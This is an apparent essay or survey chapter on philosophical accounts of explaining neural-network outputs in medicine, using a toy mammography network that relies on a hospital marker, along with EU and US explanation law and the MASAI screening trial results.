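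### Explaining as an act

Van Fraassen ties an explanation to a question, but he does not require the asker to understand the answer. Peter Achinstein comes closer to requiring this. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1983, paperback 1986), he starts with the act of explaining and treats an explanation as its product. On his account, roughly, a person explains something when she gives what she believes is a correct answer to a question in order to make the matter understandable to her audience. Nickel describes this as analyzing explanation as a kind of speech act rather than as the expression of a special kind of information. Promising is also a speech act, and the words alone do not make a promise. A novelist whose character writes "I'll pay you tomorrow" has not committed to pay anyone.

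On this account, a printout that nobody made for anyone's benefit explains nothing. But Achinstein requires only the intention to make something understandable. If the engineer expects "B was active" to help the doctor, he has explained the output to her, though not well. So even Achinstein doesn't require an explanation to succeed with its audience. He treats that as part of a separate question about how good the explanation is.

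Angela Potochnik also gives the audience a central role. Erasmus and colleagues cite her as suggesting that an explanation should have a proper relationship to its audience. A suitable explanation for a doctor considering a biopsy would presumably be about the spot and the marker, while one for an engineer repairing the network might be about B's weights.

### Variables that people understand

Some computer scientists hold a similar view for practical reasons. Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, wrote that a causal explanation of a network must use concepts or variables humans can understand, or else it "may end up as obfuscated as the original model." They accepted that one can build a causal model from individual neurons by intervening on each one. They called such a model technically correct but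 thought it a poor explanation.

Their reason was that people need to be able to ask questions in their own terms. Suppose a network detects a pedestrian in a picture, and a user wants to know whether the pedestrian's head made a difference. She cannot ask this if she can intervene only on single neurons. The doctor has the same difficulty with the density network. The engineer offers to switch off a neuron in the ninth layer, but she wants to know what would happen if a white patch were smaller.

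Harradon and colleagues tried to supply better variables. At three or four depths in a network, they inserted a small second network that compressed the activations into a few simpler images. They trained these small networks to preserve the original network's output and penalised them for scattered patterns. They then intervened on the compressed images to find out which affected the output most. They adjusted the weights of the penalties by looking at the results until the output seemed reasonable, so "understandable" meant, at least in part, understandable to the researchers.

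If a causal model of a network's neurons is already correct, saying that it must be understandable can only mean that it would otherwise fail to help people. Erasmus and colleagues could agree with that.

Better variables must also be few in number. Buijsman (2023) points out in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* that a network's calculations are far too numerous to follow and also lack an easily understandable meaning. Even if every neuron in the density network had a helpful label, the doctor would still have thousands of labels to read.

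*Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for biomedicine, defines an explanation as evidence from a model combined with the meaning that people give to it. B's activation of 0.5 would be evidence, and "B detects the hospital's marker" would be an interpretation. The engineer's list is therefore incomplete as an explanation because it lacks an interpretation, and people can get that interpretation wrong. Rizzo and colleagues give the example of a network that tells zebras from salmon. It could give the same answers whether it relies on stripes and gills or on savannas and rivers.

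They distinguish faithfulness from *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation seems to its user. They want faithfulness built into explanation methods and consider plausibility important but not essential. On this point they are closer to Erasmus and colleagues than their definition suggests.

### De Regt's test

De Regt offers a more precise test of understanding, which is whether someone can recognise what follows from a theory without exact calculation. He holds that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an explanation of it that agrees with the evidence, is internally consistent and is based on a theory whose consequences they can recognise in this way. For example, a physicist who thinks of a gas as a crowd of moving molecules can tell without any numbers that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules will move faster and hit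 the walls harder and more often.

The two-neuron network allows a fairly demanding version of this test. The faint, smooth spot with the marker had a brightness of 0.2, an irregularity of 0.1 and a probability of 0.60. If its brightness rises to 0.6, the probability falls to 0.45. Someone who has heard that the network reacts to bright, irregular spots and to the marker would probably guess that the probability rises. A person who understands the network can see why it must fall. The spot is too smooth to activate A, so brightness can act only through B, where it counts against cancer.

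Nobody can pass the test for the density network by looking at its millions of weights. A radiologist can often predict its output from her knowledge of breast tissue, because the network learned from radiologists. For example, she will predict that it calls an almost entirely white mammogram dense, and she will usually be right. She might therefore seem to pass the test without understanding the network. To find out whether she understands it, one would have to ask her about images on which she and the network disagree, because her knowledge of breast tissue would lead her to the wrong prediction on those.

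Intelligibility also depends on skill. An engineer who has worked with one type of network for years may recognise consequences that a newcomer would have to compute. De Regt accepts this and treats intelligibility as a relation between a theory and the scientists who use it.

### Useful falsehoods

If nobody can understand the network itself, Andrés Páez recommends using a simpler model that resembles it and that people can understand, according to Knoks and Raleigh's survey of the debate, *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*. Páez holds that an explanation has to be true. Simplified models are false because they only roughly approximate the network over a limited range of inputs, so they can't explain why it gave a particular output. But he thinks they can provide another kind of understanding, of the network as a whole. He compares them to an engineer's Newtonian model of a collapsing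 bridge, which is strictly false because it ignores relativity but still helps the engineer understand the bridge.

Páez concludes that opaque networks cannot have explanations in the traditional sense. Erasmus and colleagues disagree, because an account that lists a network's actual weights is true. Páez's case is stronger if he means that people have no explanation of a large network that is both true and usable.

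Will Fleisher is more favorable to simplified models. He thinks a person understands why something happened if she grasps information about the relevant causal patterns. On his account, grasping that information means accepting it and being able to use it. Scientists understand many things through models that leave out friction or treat populations as infinite, and Fleisher sees no reason in principle to hold simplified models of neural networks to a higher standard.

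The two-neuron network suggests that the size of an explanation's error for one patient is a poor guide to whether the explanation will mislead. When an image carries the marker and A is active, the score is exactly 0.5 × brightness + 4 × irregularity − 1.3. Fixing brightness at 0.5 simplifies this to 4 × irregularity − 1.05. The simpler rule gives the first patient a probability of 0.79 instead of 0.82. It is slightly wrong for nearly every patient in this group, but never by more than about six percentage points. The exact formula has no error for the first patient, but it doesn't show the marker's effect, so a doctor who used it for the same spot on an unmarked image would be off by 32 percentage points.

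It seems better to say that a simplification misleads if it gives people wrong answers to the questions they will use it for. An explanation that ignores brightness is fine for a doctor who wants to know roughly why her patient scored high, but not for an engineer testing a brighter scanner.

This standard is hard to apply to large networks. Knoks and Raleigh agree with Fleisher on the principle, but they point out that scientists who simplify a physical process choose what to leave out. With a large network, nobody knows what a simplified model has left out or when it will matter. The six-point limit above came from the exact formula, so showing that the simple explanation was safe required the complete one. Researchers can compare a simplified model's outputs with the density network's, but only on the images they test.

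Juan Durán is more sceptical. He says that a simplified model explains a network only if the two are formally connected, for example by a shared structure, and he complains that nobody specifies the connection. Knoks and Raleigh add that loose similarities are too easy to find. Durán compares simplified models to Ptolemy's astronomy, which reproduced the apparent backward motion of the planets without explaining it. Fleisher could reply that Ptolemy was wrong about the causes, whereas a good simplification is right about the main causes and omits the rest. That distinction seems right, but we can't tell from a model's outputs alone which kind of model it is.

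### Which comes first?

Erasmus and colleagues reply to these views that understanding requires an explanation, so the explanation must come first. They think that explaining things one doesn't yet understand is part of learning. They also point out that Sally might understand something that John doesn't. If explanations had to produce understanding, the same statement would then be an explanation when given to Sally but not when given to John.

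Van Fraassen would not see that as a problem, since Sally can also be one person's neighbour and not another's. Páez rejects the premise, because he thinks people can understand a network without an explanation of it. De Regt accepts that understanding a phenomenon requires an explanation, but thinks scientists must partly grasp a theory before they can use it to construct explanations. This is plausible for physics but less so for the density network, since a computer can derive any grade from the weights without anyone grasping anything.

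Hempel compared explanation to mathematical proof, which doesn't depend on who is reading it. Mathematicians have proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match, but parts of the proof are too long to check without a computer. Erasmus and colleagues cite it as an example of reasoning that nobody can hold in mind. Most mathematicians accept the proof, though many would like one that shows them why the theorem is true.

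Much of this dispute is about the word "explanation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Hempel and Salmon agreed that background knowledge affects whether an explanation enlightens anyone. Traditional accounts can also accept that people's interests determine which contrast they ask about. The views conflict only if interests still matter once the question is fully specified. Suppose the doctor asks for a comparison with the smooth-edged cyst at her own hospital. Then the irregular edge made the difference, whoever is asking, and anyone can rerun the network to check. "Neuron A was active" is also true and accounts for the difference too. Erasmus and colleagues would count both answers as explanations, while Harradon and colleagues would say that only the first serves the doctor well, but they don't disagree about any fact concerning the network or the doctor.

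If everyone replaced the word "explanation" with "causal account" or "understood account", they could agree that the engineer has a causal account of the output, and that the doctor has no understood account until somebody tells her what B detects. They would still have to decide what to demand of a medical network. If a hospital's contract requires an "explainable" system, the supplier could hand over the weights and claim to have complied, so whoever drafts the contract should specify which kind of account the hospital needs.

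They would also still disagree about whether an account that people understand must be causally correct. Páez and Fleisher allow some falsehood, and Durán thinks many of the results are not explanations. It is also unclear whether anyone can explain a network with eleven million weights in a way that a doctor can follow and that would still have warned her about the marker.

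## The view that doctors and patients are owed reasons, not only causes

When a doctor recommends a biopsy and her patient asks why, the patient wants to hear reasons, such as "the spot has an irregular edge, spots like that are often cancer, and the procedure is fairly safe." In principle, the doctor could instead describe what happened in her brain, by saying that light from the scan reached her eyes, certain cells fired and set off others, and eventually she said "biopsy." A patient who was a neurologist might follow every step of that explanation and still not have an answer to the question.

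If networks are like the doctor's brain in this respect, a causal account of an output could be complete and easy to follow and still give the doctor no reason to accept it. Queloz (2025), in *Explainability Through Systematicity*, distinguishes two ways a network can be opaque. People may be unable to follow its workings, or they may be unable to tell why they should accept its output. He thinks the second problem is often more pressing. A doctor faces it when she has to decide whether to rely on a score of 0.82 for a patient who is waiting.

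### Motives and good reasons

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) draw on a distinction from the philosophy of action between motivating and normative reasons. A *motivating reason* is what moved someone to act, as that person saw it, while a *normative reason* actually counts in favour of the act. In their example, John suspects he has caught a blood-borne disease. He gives blood at a donation van because he knows the service will test it and tell him the result, and he can't be bothered to see his doctor. His motive explains the donation, but he had no good reason to donate, because a visit to the doctor would have told him the same thing without putting anyone at risk.

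Babic and colleagues think that people affected by automated decisions should care about good reasons, not motives, and they compare this with American appeals courts. An appeals judge may suspect that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, is too friendly to the police, but she still considers only whether the reasons in his written opinion are sound.

Suppose a network places a patient called Tom low in the queue for a kidney. On this view, he is owed an account of how badly he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, how he compares with the others in the queue, and whether the system respects moral limits such as ignoring his race. Explanation software such as LIME can't supply this, because its simple formula for Tom would differ from its formula for the next patient, and it doesn't track moral considerations.

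They go further and claim that understanding an algorithm is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting it. To show that understanding isn't sufficient, they imagine an algorithm for allocating organs that is simple and fair, except that it lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood this algorithm would trust it less.

That is true, but the example also shows why understanding is useful. People stop trusting the algorithm because they find out about the cars. They could have found out from the pattern of outcomes, but only if someone had thought to compare drivers of red sports cars with everyone else. The hospital's marker raises the same difficulty. A doctor could have justified a biopsy for the patient with the faint, smooth spot by pointing to the network's score of 0.60 and its good record, and that would have looked sound until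 someone worked out what neuron B was doing.

### Explaining a network by its beliefs and goals

Zerilli (2020), in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, thinks we can often explain networks the way we explain people. He imagines a town council that bans tall buildings. The council would explain the ban better by saying that it wants to protect the area's recreational facilities and believes the ban is necessary to do so than by publishing scans of its members' brains taken before the vote. A belief and a goal are usually all anyone needs to judge whether the council acted sensibly.

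He takes the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three ways to predict what a thing will do. One can use physics, use knowledge of its design, or treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett called the last of these the *intentional stance*, and his favourite example was a chess computer. To predict its next move, one can assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, rank its 20 or 30 legal moves from wisest to silliest, and expect one of the top four. This is much easier than following the electrons or reading millions of lines of code. After the move, the same assumption lets someone who knows chess ask whether it was a good way to win.

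Zerilli argues that an explanation people will use to judge a decision must be brief and must let them predict the system's outputs for other inputs, including new ones, significantly better than chance. It need not be complete, or even faithful to how the network computes. He defends this partly by comparing networks with people. He sees no obvious reason to hold a network to a stricter standard than the human whose job it takes over, and nobody can fully explain a human decision either. According to *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust*, a study of symptom-checking apps, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton similarly argues that networks needn't provide explanations because humans can't explain their own neural processes.

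Zerilli means that something in a network plays the role that beliefs play when we interpret a person, not that networks literally have beliefs. In a network that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, the facts entered about a prisoner and the generalisations learned in training play this role. One generalisation might be that offenders over 21 whose offence rates above 8 out of 10 are high risk. Anyone who knows the generalisations can predict many of the scores. Zerilli cites a real American risk tool, perhaps not a neural network, that used 137 variables. Researchers could predict its results from just two, the offender's age and number of previous convictions.

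His best example is a network that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs in its training data had snow in the background. "It believes that snow indicates a wolf, and this picture has snow in it" is a short explanation that lets anyone who knows what a wolf is reject the conclusion. His medical example is a network that classifies a tumour as malignant. One might explain the classification by citing the network's belief that the tumour resembles others it takes to be malignant, much as doctors cite earlier cases to support a treatment.

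Zerilli accepts that some cases need more:

- If many properties of the input contribute about equally, a short list of them won't predict the output, and a full list won't be short.
- Very simple systems hardly make "decisions" at all, so we may as well ask for the whole calculation, which is usually available.
- Engineers who want to repair or improve a network need to know how it works.
- Sometimes we know what a system relied on but not what to make of it.

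The last case matters most in medicine. A system might find that patients with asthma are more likely to recover from pneumonia. Zerilli attributes this to hospitals treating such patients more aggressively. A doctor who heard only that the system "believes asthma is a good sign" could not tell whether to send such a patient home. Zerilli adds that some strange correlations have no known explanation, and that dismissing them for that reason alone would be rash.

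### Graff's reply

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that this is a mistake. Philosophers have two main kinds of theory about how a person's motivating reasons explain their actions, and he thinks neither fits neural networks.

Some theories hold that a motivating reason is a state of the person that causes her action or disposes her towards it. But people also treat their reasons as counting in favour of what they do, and Graff finds it unclear how a network's internal states could produce that attitude. Other theories hold that to give someone's reasons is to interpret her, showing why the decision seemed good to her. This requires the decision-maker to have recognisable beliefs and concerns, and whoever explains the decision must be able to answer further questions accurately about why the decision-maker thought it was good. Graff argues that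 opaque networks and the software that explains them fail these requirements.

He concludes that the output of explanation software is better regarded as causal explanation, because talk of reasons could create false expectations and lead users to rely on a network too much. In his doctoral dissertation, *Decision-makers without Reasons* (2026), Graff goes further and argues that AI systems don't have moral reasons because they don't share our "form of life", a phrase from Wittgenstein.

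### Both views on a cancer prediction

Suppose a company sells the two-neuron network with a belief-and-goal explanation: "Its goal is to rate the risk of cancer. It believes that bright spots with irregular edges are often cancer, and this spot is bright and irregular." The explanation is brief, and a doctor can compare it with what she knows about tumours. We can test how well it predicts the network's ratings by using the first patient's spot and the faint, smooth one, each with and without the hospital's marker.

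| Spot | Probability with marker | Probability without marker |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, irregular | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Faint, smooth | 0.60 | 0.12 |

The doctor will expect either image of the bright, irregular spot to score higher than either image of the faint, smooth one. She gets three of these four comparisons right and is wrong only when the faint spot has the marker and the bright one doesn't. That is better than guessing, so the explanation does reasonably well by Zerilli's standard, but it leaves out the marker's effect on the score, which is what she most needed to know.

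Zerilli could fairly reply that the list of beliefs was incomplete. If the company added "it believes that the marker indicates cancer," the doctor could dismiss that belief as easily as the one about snow. But his two conditions would not have required the company to look for the missing belief. He asks only that such explanations predict no worse than the ones people give for their own decisions, and that seems too weak a standard for software that could be wrong in the same way at every hospital that buys it.

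Citing similar tumours has the same weakness. Suppose software searches for training images with activations similar to those for the faint, smooth spot with the marker, where A is 0 and B is 0.8. Every image without the marker has a B of 0, so it differs by at least 0.8. An image with the marker and an inactive A differs by at most 0.4. If there are enough images of this second kind, all the "similar" tumours will come from images with the marker. A doctor who looks at them may notice the label in the corner of each, or she may conclude that faint, smooth spots are more dangerous than she thought.

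Graff's point becomes clear when the doctor asks a follow-up question. A radiologist who says she relied on the irregular edge can explain why tumours have such edges and why a missed tumour would be worse than an unnecessary biopsy. If a colleague accuses her of relying on the marker, she may admit the mistake. She may also argue that patients at a cancer centre more often have cancer, and he can object that this patient came for routine screening. The network can't do any of this. Neuron A multiplies the irregularity by 2 because training produced that weight. The doctor can defend the network's use of irregular edges, but she would be giving her own reasons.

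A language model that reads scans could produce an answer to each of those questions. Queloz notes that such models can generate explanations for their outputs, but that these explanations sometimes contradict the facts or the model's other outputs. Fluent answers would not satisfy Graff unless they were also accurate.

Zerilli and Graff disagree more about wording than about practice. "Snow in the picture raised the score for 'wolf'" is a causal explanation, and it lets people reject the output as easily as an explanation that refers to the network's beliefs would. Zerilli allows that explanations without beliefs or goals can be adequate if they are brief and predict well. A doctor therefore loses little by following Graff's advice, and she avoids suggesting that the network has weighed anything.

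*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* points out another weakness in the comparison with people. People who give reasons for a decision often hold themselves to those reasons afterwards. A radiologist who tells her colleagues that she recommended a biopsy because of irregular edges will feel some pressure to recommend one the next time she sees such edges, even if they weren't why she recommended the first. Explanation software puts no such pressure on a network, so users can't count on the network's next output to fit the last explanation.

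### What doctors and patients need grounds for

Patients need reasons in order to consent. A patient has to weigh the same risks of a biopsy as her doctor does. The marker is relevant to that decision, unlike the network's activations. Jongepier and Keymolen (2022), in *Explanation and Agency*, consider explanations especially important in medicine because medical decisions so strongly affect a patient's chances of living a good life. But explanations don't resolve every question about consent. Babic and colleagues discuss a network that predicts when patients will die. Telling a patient how it reached its prediction would not settle whether she should hear the prediction at all.

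Reasons give a doctor who is asked for a second opinion something to check. If she hears that the lower edge of the spot is irregular, she can look at it, whereas a score of 0.82 alone gives her only a number to agree or disagree with. But pointing to part of an image may not be enough. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) imagines software that highlights the parts of a breast scan that most influenced a "high risk" rating. Even if the highlighted parts look relevant, they give a doctor who disagrees with the rating little reason to change her mind.

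Anyone contesting an error also needs to know what to contest. *Explanatory machine learning for justified trust in human-AI collaboration* gives the example of a network that names the right type of tumour because of a text mark at the border of the image. Nobody would complain about that patient's result, since it was correct. But relying on the mark could produce a wrong result for the next patient, and only someone who knew about the mark could predict that.

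Finally, Hatherley and colleagues report a worry that opaque systems make it hard to decide who is to blame, or legally liable, when a patient is harmed. A doctor who could not have assessed the score can say she had no way of knowing it was wrong, and the manufacturer can say the decision was hers. If she can check the grounds for the score, it is fairer to hold her accountable, though it may also be easier to blame her for the manufacturer's mistake.

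It doesn't follow that everyone should have a right to an explanation of every output. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that such a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. That seems plausible here because the four purposes require different information, and sometimes the useful information is the network's error rate.

### When a less accurate system might serve patients better

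If reasons are useful, a hospital might be right to choose a network that is slightly worse at finding cancer but easier to understand. The philosopher Alex John London has called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", because accuracy saves lives. Hatherley and colleagues reply that patients benefit only from what doctors do with a network's output, and that doctors tend to reject systems they find opaque. If so, always preferring the more accurate network could also lead to deaths.

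An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose that, among 1,000 women with breast cancer, doctors on their own detect the cancer in 800, an opaque network in 900 and an interpretable one in 870. Suppose also that whether doctors follow the network or ignore it does not depend on whether it is right.

| System | How often doctors follow it | Tumours found |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 50% | 850 |
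| Interpretable | 90% | 863 |
| Opaque | 90% | 890 |

The interpretable network does better only as long as doctors follow the opaque one in fewer than 63% of cases. It would lose this advantage if doctors' reluctance to follow the opaque network wore off with experience. Hatherley and colleagues argue that designers have a reason to respect doctors' preference even if it is unfounded, but a hospital could also try to change that preference.

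The interpretable network has a more lasting advantage if its explanations help doctors recognise its mistakes. If doctors followed it except where an explanation exposed an error, and so found 40 of the 130 tumours it missed, the total would be 910, more than the opaque network finds by itself. Experiments would have to show whether explanations do help doctors tell good outputs from bad ones. If software sorts scans and no doctor looks at the ones it clears, explanations can't help doctors find the tumours it missed, so the more accurate system is better.

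The software's role also matters. Hatherley and colleagues cite interviews in which some pathologists wanted a system only to flag suspicious areas, and didn't mind if it was somewhat inaccurate, because they would examine those areas anyway. That makes sense for false alarms but less for missed tumours, since a pathologist may look less carefully at an area the system hasn't flagged.

A hospital may not always have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that interpretable models can often match opaque ones, particularly when the data are meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure. Hatherley and colleagues note that Rudin and a co-author also cite successes with images. Babic and colleagues are less optimistic about images, and point out that an equally good simple model may not exist.

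### What the law requires

Two European laws and one American law are relevant to the engineer's list of activations. He could not comply with any of them just by handing over the list.

| Rule | Who must inform whom | What they must explain | Would activations be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation responsible for the data informs the person concerned | The logic of an automated decision | No |
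| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The system's provider informs the organisation using it | How to interpret the output and use it properly | Not by themselves |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the system informs the person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No |
| US decision-support rule | The software's maker informs the clinician | The basis of a recommendation | No |

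Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted these words in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit rating by Dun & Bradstreet. According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, a court in Vienna had ruled that the customer was entitled to the mathematical formula behind the rating, among other things.

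The Court of Justice instead requires the company to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of his data it used and how, according to the press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). It might be appropriate to tell him how far different data would have changed the result. Merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation, and Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* reports that neither is a complex formula or a detailed list of the steps. Trade secrets don't automatically override the customer's right to an explanation, but a company can ask a court or regulator to weigh them against that right.

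The engineer's list is such a list of steps. Erasmus and colleagues could still call it an explanation, but it would not satisfy the court. The statement "Without the hospital's marker, your score would have been 0.50" comes much closer to what the judgment requires.

A patient may not be able to use this right, however, because it chiefly concerns decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, and a doctor normally decides whether to order a biopsy. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if someone else relies heavily on it. A patient could try the same argument against a hospital whose doctors almost always follow the network.

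The EU's AI Act classes most software that diagnoses disease from scans as "high-risk". Article 13 requires providers to make such systems transparent enough for hospitals to interpret the output and use it appropriately, but it gives patients nothing directly. The instructions must include the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, information that helps explain its output. *Explainable AI needs formalization* warns that people commonly misinterpret the results of current explanation methods, so adding one to a product may not help hospitals interpret or use its output properly.

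Article 86 does give individuals the right to ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision that seriously affects them. But it covers only systems listed in the act's Annex III, such as software that prioritises emergency patients or assesses eligibility for public healthcare services. Medical devices count as high-risk under a different part of the act, so Article 86 does not cover a network that reads mammograms unless the network also has a use listed in Annex III.

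The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, has also delayed these duties. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), the high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date is for the uses in Annex III and the second is for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, so Article 13 will apply to a mammogram reader from August 2028. Article 86 is in a separate chapter that was due to apply from August 2026, but it relies on the same definition of high-risk systems, so it is less clear whether the delay affects it.

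American law gives developers an incentive, rather than a duty, to explain their software's recommendations. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinicians' decisions does not count as a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. In guidance last revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recommends a plain-language description of the software's logic, data and validation, along with the patient information behind a recommendation. A list of a neural network's activations would be of little use to a clinician reviewing a recommendation.

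Another condition excludes software that analyses medical images. A network that reads scans is therefore a medical device however well its predictions are explained, and its manufacturer has to satisfy the FDA's requirements for safety and effectiveness. The decision-support rule doesn't require the manufacturer to explain those predictions.

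## The view that medicine needs proof of reliability rather than explanations

Some philosophers think medicine should require proof, as the FDA does, that every network is safe and effective, but should not also require explanations. The best known of them is Alex John London, who called the blanket preference for simpler models a lethal prejudice. He thinks a doctor looking at a score of 0.82 needs to know how the network has performed in careful tests on patients like hers, and she can't learn that from any account of its neurons. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls this position *reliabilism*.

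### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

The ancient Greeks thought that an expert should be able to explain why her methods work. Structural engineers can mostly do this, because they understand loads and materials well enough to predict how a bridge will behave before anyone builds it, and they can justify each decision to a client. London thinks people expect the same of doctors, and therefore of software that advises doctors, but that medicine often can't meet this standard because much about the causes of disease is unknown.

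Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieves pain. When London wrote in 2019, they had used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century, and it was still uncertain why it works. The evidence that these drugs helped was much better than any theory of how they worked.

London's more troubling examples are plausible theories that misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, a very extensive operation for breast cancer, because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. Many experts expected vitamins to protect against cancer, but the researchers stopped the trial early because people taking them were developing lung cancer and dying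 at higher rates than those who weren't.

Like Zerilli, London points out that human judgment is often opaque too. When a patient is older or sicker than the people in a trial, her doctor adjusts the treatment using associations he may be unable to state, and an equally good doctor might adjust it differently.

These examples show that a treatment can deserve trust before anyone can explain it. But a theory of how aspirin works is about the patient's body, whereas the doctor who asks about neuron B wants to know what the device is measuring. A closer comparison would be a blood test whose manufacturer couldn't say which substance it detects. Few doctors can explain how an ultrasound machine works, as Grote points out, but engineers can.

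London has a good reply to the case of the pneumonia system that rated patients with asthma as low risk. He says the system was right about what could be predicted from its data, which was who is likely to die under usual care, including the extra care that patients with asthma get. The rating becomes dangerous if a hospital uses it to decide who can do without that care. London would therefore approve a network only for particular tasks, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. He wants developers to test it on data from several places, then compare it with usual care in trials that measure what happens to patients. He also wants hospitals to keep checking it afterwards.

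Few networks could meet this demanding standard just by scoring well on a test set. Meeting it still depends on someone partly understanding the system. People had to notice the odd way the system handled asthma before they could ask what it was predicting.

### Trusting a method that nobody can follow

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that explanation software doesn't solve the problem of opacity. Suppose a hospital can't follow how a network works, so it buys a second program that draws heatmaps of what the network relied on. The heatmaps look convincing, but the doctor can't follow how the second program works either, and it may leave out something important, so she needs a reason to trust it too.

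That is a fair objection to trusting heatmaps without checking them. It is weaker against explanations that an engineer can test by intervening, for example by removing the hospital's marker from an image, because the engineer doesn't have to trust the program that suggested the explanation.

Durán and Jongsma's alternative, *computational reliabilism*, adapts a view about when scientists may trust computer simulations. Grote lists four kinds of evidence that it calls for:

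- verification and validation, which broadly means checking that the software computes what its designers intended and that its results match known cases;
- robustness analysis, which means checking whether the results hold up when conditions change;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses;
- expert knowledge.

The two-neuron network would pass the first check if the known cases came from the same hospitals as its training data. Robustness analysis could expose the problem, but only if someone thought to vary the marker. Blurring the spot or brightening it slightly would not reveal what B actually detects. Grote objects that the four conditions are too vague to apply, since nobody has worked out what each requires of a medical network. He also thinks it inadequate to define a reliable network as one that is more likely to be right than an unreliable one, because a slight improvement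 on a bad predecessor would then count as reliable.

Durán and Jongsma think an algorithm's reliability justifies a doctor in believing its result, but they don't think it settles what she should do. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues reply in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021) that they find some of these arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear.

Geoffrey Hinton made the case for reliability in a 2020 Twitter post. He asked readers to suppose they had cancer and had to choose between a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate and an AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate that can't explain how it works. He then asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal.

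Most people would presumably say no, and that seems right. But the cure rates are given in the example, and a real patient would need to know whether the 90% applies to her. Suppose the AI surgeon cures only 45% of patients in a group that makes up a tenth of the total, and 95% of everyone else. Its overall rate is still 90%, but a patient in that group would do much better with the human surgeon if his rate is 80% for everyone. She could learn this from separate results for her group, if somebody had collected them, or from an account of what goes wrong in the AI surgeon's operations.

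### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) is close to what London asks for. Between April 2021 and December 2022, its researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to one of two groups. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the design in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

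The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 or more, Transpara also marked suspicious places in the image, and the radiologists were supposed to switch these marks on only after reading the image themselves. Radiologists made every decision to recall, but the researchers told them to recall women in the top 1% for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

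The trial's main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round, and tend to be aggressive. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts of interval cancers.

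| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes.

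The result for interval cancers is weaker than some headlines suggest. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that AI support reduces diagnoses in the following years by 12%, but chance could easily account for the difference between 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without it. Gommers and colleagues estimate that the true difference could plausibly be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. They had decided in advance to call the new method "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase of 20%, so it narrowly met that standard.

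The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because most of it comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, not from the 11 fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that radiologists found at screening, which was 338 out of 420 in the AI group. If that group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78%. Many of the additional cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and a few might never have harmed anyone. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the mildest kind of early cancer, which is reassuring, but they found nine more of an intermediate kind that could include some of these harmless cases.

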